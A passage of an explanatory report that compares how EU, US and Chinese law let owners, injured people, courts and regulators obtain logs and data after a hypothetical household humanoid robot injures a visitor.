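The AI Act's logging duty therefore takes effect too late to apply to the accident in Munich. The Machinery Regulation applies early enough, but it may not cover household robots.

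### What the owner can ask for

The Data Act gives the user of a connected product a right to the data that its use generates. Under Article 4, the company holding the data must give the user whatever is readily available, free of charge and in the same quality as its own copy. Article 5 lets the user have the data sent to someone else, such as a laboratory. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also let the user access the data directly where technically feasible.

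The family could ask the maker for the joint positions, grip forces and error messages from that afternoon. They could also compare the maker's answer with a recording of traffic at their router. If the robot sent far more data than the maker returned, they could ask the maker about the difference.

Data count as readily available only if the company has them or can get them without disproportionate effort, so the family can't demand a recording that the robot has overwritten. The right also excludes information that the company derives by further processing. It covers the force sensor's reading but may not cover the software's conclusion that the visitor's finger was part of the cup, even though that conclusion could explain the accident. The Act's preamble also excludes audiovisual content, so a maker could argue for withholding the camera pictures.

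The maker can also withhold trade secrets if the owner won't agree to confidentiality measures. In exceptional cases it can refuse outright, but it must show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage and notify the authority. The owner can challenge the refusal.

### What the injured visitor can ask for

The visitor neither owns nor rents the robot, so the Data Act gives her no rights. However, Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, normally within a month. This could include video in which she appears and a transcript of what she said to the robot.

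The maker may not know that the woman who wrote to it is the one in the video, so she would have to give the date, the time and probably the owner's name. If the video exists only on the robot, she needs the family's help, because the GDPR exempts purely household activities. The family may hesitate if they fear she will blame them for the robot's settings.

A copy of her own data is unlikely to explain the grip. She would also need the software version, the results of the maker's force tests and any reports of similar injuries, none of which are data about her.

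### What a court can order

To get those, the visitor has to sue. The new Product Liability Directive, which each country applies through its national law, treats software as a product and makes it easier to get evidence from a manufacturer. Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. An X-ray, a photograph of her hand and a statement from the family would probably be enough. The court must then be able to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that the maker has at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate.

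The maker can't refuse to disclose evidence simply by calling it a trade secret. The court weighs the maker's interest in secrecy and can limit who sees the documents or hold part of the hearing in private. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could have helped the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident, who struggled to read its log.

Article 10 makes refusal risky. A court must presume that the robot was defective in any of three situations:

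- The maker fails to disclose evidence that it was obliged to disclose.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use.

A fourth rule applies if the maker cooperates and the evidence is still too complex for the visitor to prove her case. She then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This could matter a lot with a learned policy, because a maker could hand over billions of weights without making the cause of the grip any clearer. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with tests showing that the hand can't exceed a safe force.

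The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a maker that kept no recording has nothing to disclose, and its failure to produce one does not obviously trigger the first presumption. The directive's preamble partly closes this gap by treating a product that lacks a legally required logging function as breaking a mandatory safety requirement. The maker of a robot without the required log could therefore face a presumption of defect from the start of the trial. According to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, EU law attaches a "defined legal consequence" to missing evidence about how a machine behaved.

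If the maker is in China or the United States, the visitor may prefer to sue the European importer, which is also liable under the directive. But the importer may never have had access to the robot's server logs.

### What a regulator can demand

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains the most specific recording duties. It generally applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Machines that reach the EU market before then must comply with the older 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), so a maker's recording duties can differ for otherwise identical robots sold just before and just after that date.

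Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software. Section 1.2.1 requires the log of interventions and new safety-software versions to remain available for five years after each upload. It also requires machines whose control systems have "self-evolving" behaviour to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for one year.

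An authority in Munich could use these records to find out whether the maker changed the grip limit in March and whether the safety system registered excessive force in April. An owner could not, because both sets of records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Judges will have to settle whether a court can order a maker to disclose them in a private lawsuit.

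The storage periods also don't match the time allowed for lawsuits. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive. If the visitor waits 14 months, the maker may already have lawfully deleted the record of the safety decision, though it must still keep the record of the software version for almost four years or more, depending on when the software was uploaded. Her lawyer should write to the maker immediately and ask it to preserve everything.

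All this assumes that the Machinery Regulation applies. Article 2 excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they are covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is less clear whether it is also a household appliance, because it does the work of a dishwasher loader or a vacuum cleaner but also walks around and hands things to people, and the same model may work in a factory. If the authority accepts that a humanoid sold for housework is an appliance, the five-year and one-year records are no longer compulsory. The visitor would then also lose the presumption of defect based on a missing log, unless another law required the log.

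The word "self-evolving" causes a similar difficulty. It clearly covers a robot that retrains itself every night, but a maker could argue that it excludes a policy whose weights stay fixed after the sale, even though that policy learned its behaviour from data.

An authority can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if it needs them to check compliance. But the European Union defines source code as software written in a programming language so that humans can understand it without ambiguity. A short program that limits a robot's grip force meets this definition, but the weights of the learned policy it limits do not, so an authority might be able to read only the program.

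### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act is meant to regulate learned systems more closely. Article 12 of the original 2024 text, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help identify dangerous situations and monitor the system after sale. The article doesn't mention grip force, the sender of a command or the version of the weights. It prescribes specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, so a robot maker would have to decide which events are relevant.

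Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months and to give them to a competent authority on request. Under Article 74, authorities can get full access to a system's documentation and training data where they need it. They can demand source code only if other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so an authority that learns why the robot gripped too hard might not be free to publish the reason.

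The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery to reduce duplicate rules. An auditor who wants a humanoid's logs should check the amended text first, because the duty to keep them may come from the Machinery Regulation instead. A companion robot could still fall under the AI Act solely because it reads its owner's emotions.

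### Accidents and intrusions

An authority can investigate only if it hears about the accident. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires a manufacturer to report, without undue delay, any accident in which its consumer product killed someone or seriously harmed their health. A broken finger might meet that standard, but the manufacturer can't report an accident it doesn't know about, so the visitor or the family should complain to the authority themselves.

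The Cyber Resilience Act adds shorter deadlines if an intruder made the robot close its hand. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These reporting duties also cover products put on the market before the rest of the Act applies.

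From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of new products must also have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, list the software components in each product, and provide security updates. Hypershell, which turned away outside researchers' reports, would need a different policy to sell new models in the EU. The Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, such as when data is accessed or changed, but lets users opt out. An owner who opts out for privacy will have fewer records after an intrusion.

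### A robot that falls over when it stops

Regulators also lack an agreed way to test for one of a humanoid's basic hazards, losing its balance. According to *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, no published type C standard (a safety standard that covers one kind of machine in detail) exists for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The International Organization for Standardization started work on one, ISO 25785-1, in 2025.

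The Machinery Regulation's general rules show why such robots need their own standard. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the power to its actuators. A robot arm that is bolted to the floor stays where it is if its brakes hold, but a humanoid whose legs lose power falls over. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.7 m ≈ 410 joules,

about as much as a 6 kg bowling ball dropped from seven metres.

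The regulation lets a machine keep its power on during an operational stop if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, but it may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel before it switches off its legs. The regulation doesn't specify how long kneeling may take, how far the robot may move meanwhile, or what it should do if it is gripping a person's hand.

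The stability rule fits humanoids even less well. It requires the manufacturer to provide a means of anchoring any machine whose shape does not make it stable enough, but a humanoid anchored to the floor can't walk. Another rule prohibits a machine from dropping what it holds when the power or the network connection fails, which is difficult for a robot that is itself falling over.

Without a detailed standard, each maker chooses its own stop test, and an auditor can't easily compare the results. A visitor who claims a falling robot broke a mandatory safety requirement would also have to argue about what "stable enough" means for a machine that never stands completely still. The European Commission could respond by requiring outside assessment. The regulation lets it add a category of machine to its strictest list if the category poses a serious inherent risk, and a lack of suitable standards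 is one permitted reason.

### The American list of foreign-made robots

The United States has restricted new foreign-produced robots because they might contain hidden functions, but the restriction doesn't require anyone to look for them. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced advanced robotic devices to its Covered List, which bars new models from getting that authorisation. The day before, a group of government agencies had sent it a formal finding that these robots pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC has to implement such findings and can't add equipment to the list on its own initiative.

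A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) describes the devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds. The full definition is more technical. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), it covers machines that:

- move on the ground at a distance from a human operator
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock
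- contain a sensor and controlling software
- have a connection capable of at least 200 kbit/s.

The last condition concerns what the connection can carry, so sending as little telemetry as the Unitree G1 does would not take a robot off the list. The list excludes, among other things, drones, road vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

According to the finding, dependence on foreign robots could disrupt supply, and the robots' network connections could let hostile actors collect data on Americans or take control of the machines. Sidley says the evidence includes a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of household robots. This sounds like the flaw Sammy Azdoufal found in DJI's vacuums.

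The restrictions apply only to new models. Shops can still import and sell already authorised models, owners can keep their robots, and the listing doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. A separate bill, the GUARD Act, would stop the US military from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it in July 2026 as part of a larger defence bill.

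Without an exception, the ban on changes to listed equipment would have stopped makers of older models from issuing even minor security patches. On the same day as the listing, the FCC waived the ban for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, at least until 1 January 2029. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes.

### Sixty-six per cent domestic

The listing counts a robot as domestic, rather than "foreign-produced", if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Assembly in Hayward is therefore not enough by itself to make 1X's NEO a domestic robot. A robot's software has little bearing on whether it counts as foreign-produced.

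Suppose a humanoid assembled in Texas contains $10,000 worth of components, including $6,000 worth from America. At 60%, it counts as foreign-produced. If the maker replaces $600 worth of imported aluminium parts with American ones at the same price, the share rises to 66%. The robot is then domestic and no longer on the list, although its cameras, its policy and the servers it sends data to are unchanged. Sidley confirms that the definition does not depend on where a company designed the robot.

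Makers of foreign-produced robots can apply for a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself. They must disclose their ownership, manufacturing locations and supply chain, and the origin of the robot's design and onboard software. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, floor space and investment, and report on it every quarter. The deadline for applications is 1 January 2028. The department could learn something about the software from these disclosures, but Sidley describes the process as industrial policy, and the production plan doesn't show what a robot's microphone records.

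There is a serious security argument for excluding robots without inspecting each one. A government that could compel a company to send a harmful update wouldn't need to hide anything in the robot before the sale, so even a perfect audit could miss the threat, whereas excluding the robot would avoid this problem.

However, this argument depends on who controls the maker and its updates, while the listing depends on where the maker builds the robot and buys its parts. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the rule is neutral between countries but is widely seen as targeting Chinese technology. As written, the rule excludes a new model from Germany and admits a robot with Chinese software if enough of its parts are American. An earlier US rule on connected cars fits the argument better because it is based on links to China or Russia.

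The listing also leaves robots from American makers unexamined, though these makers can hide a recording function or leave a server open as easily as foreign ones. SharkNinja, an American company, had such a security flaw in its robot vacuums. The listing does not require any maker to keep a log or show one to anybody. US courts and regulators can more easily get documents and testimony from a company in the United States, as defenders of the rule could point out. This is a real advantage after an accident, but it comes from the location of the company and its records.

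It may even make independent inspection harder. A US laboratory can still buy models that the FCC authorised earlier, but it can't buy a new foreign model in an ordinary shop. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will also need licences to ship certain legged robots, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

### Crash reports with parts left out

In the United States, NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires makers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance systems. As amended in June 2025, it sets a five-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA publishes the data, and it penalised Cruise under the order for failing to report that a Cruise vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

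Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The agency still receives them, but an outsider may see only the date, place, injuries and other public details, without the parts most useful for finding out which software was running and why the vehicle acted as it did. Tesla has used such requests to keep its written accounts out of the public data.

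No equivalent order covers humanoids. If the accident with the cup happened in Ohio, the maker's main reporting duty would be to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which a manufacturer must inform within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury. Unlike a car company, which has to report a crash because it happened, a robot company first has to decide whether the injury suggests such a defect or risk. The commission generally has to give a manufacturer notice and time to comment before it publishes information that identifies the company.

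The owner in Ohio would have no general federal right to the robot's data. Residents of some states, including California, can ask larger companies for personal information about themselves. The visitor's best option would again be a lawsuit. In a US federal court, each side can demand relevant documents, including internal messages, from the other before trial, and a judge can issue an order to protect trade secrets.

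In US federal courts, if a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence for a lawsuit and nobody can replace it, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. The judge in the Benavides case found too little evidence of such intent. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence it has, even if the maker did not mean to hide anything.

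### China's plan for companion robots

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced plans to write a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Under the proposal, a robot would have to keep telling people that it is a robot while it is switched on, and it could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact and could switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.

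The proposal has no legal force. It is a plan to develop a standard, though some reports call it a draft standard. The ministry is accepting comments on it from 3 to 9 December, together with plans for eight other standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the ministry has allowed 18 months for each, so the texts would be due around the middle of 2028 if work started at once. The identity reminder also needs clarifying. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) describes it as a message at switch-on and periodic reminders, not a continuous signal.

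Several of the planned rules concern evidence. Makers would have to get informed consent to collect data, provide automatic protection in private settings and encrypt stored biometric data. They would also have to delete data within set times and irreversibly destroy all data on scrapped robots. The standard would also cover tracing responsibility, and every robot would carry a unique, unalterable code. The consent rule could remedy one of the faults Alias reported in the G1. Unitree itself helped draft the proposal, along with AgiBot and UBTech, according to 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人？*.

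A separate draft would give each robot, whatever its type, its own identification code. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) reports that the code would include the maker, the product and a serial number, and that comments were due by 5 December. By May, a platform for humanoids had already issued codes for more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. The platform is designed to track each robot from manufacture to disposal.

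If the accident with the cup happened in Shenzhen under these rules, an investigator could use the code to find out exactly which robot was involved, who made it and perhaps who had owned it before. The code would not identify the software version, because a robot keeps its serial number through every update. The visitor could already ask for a copy of her personal data under China's personal information law.

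The deletion rules would protect a family that throws out an old robot full of video from its home, but they could work against someone injured by a robot. A maker or an owner could scrap the robot after the accident and destroy the only record of what happened, apparently while fully complying with the standard. To prevent this, the ministry could require the maker to seal a copy of the log whenever somebody reports an injury, and to keep it until the investigation ends.
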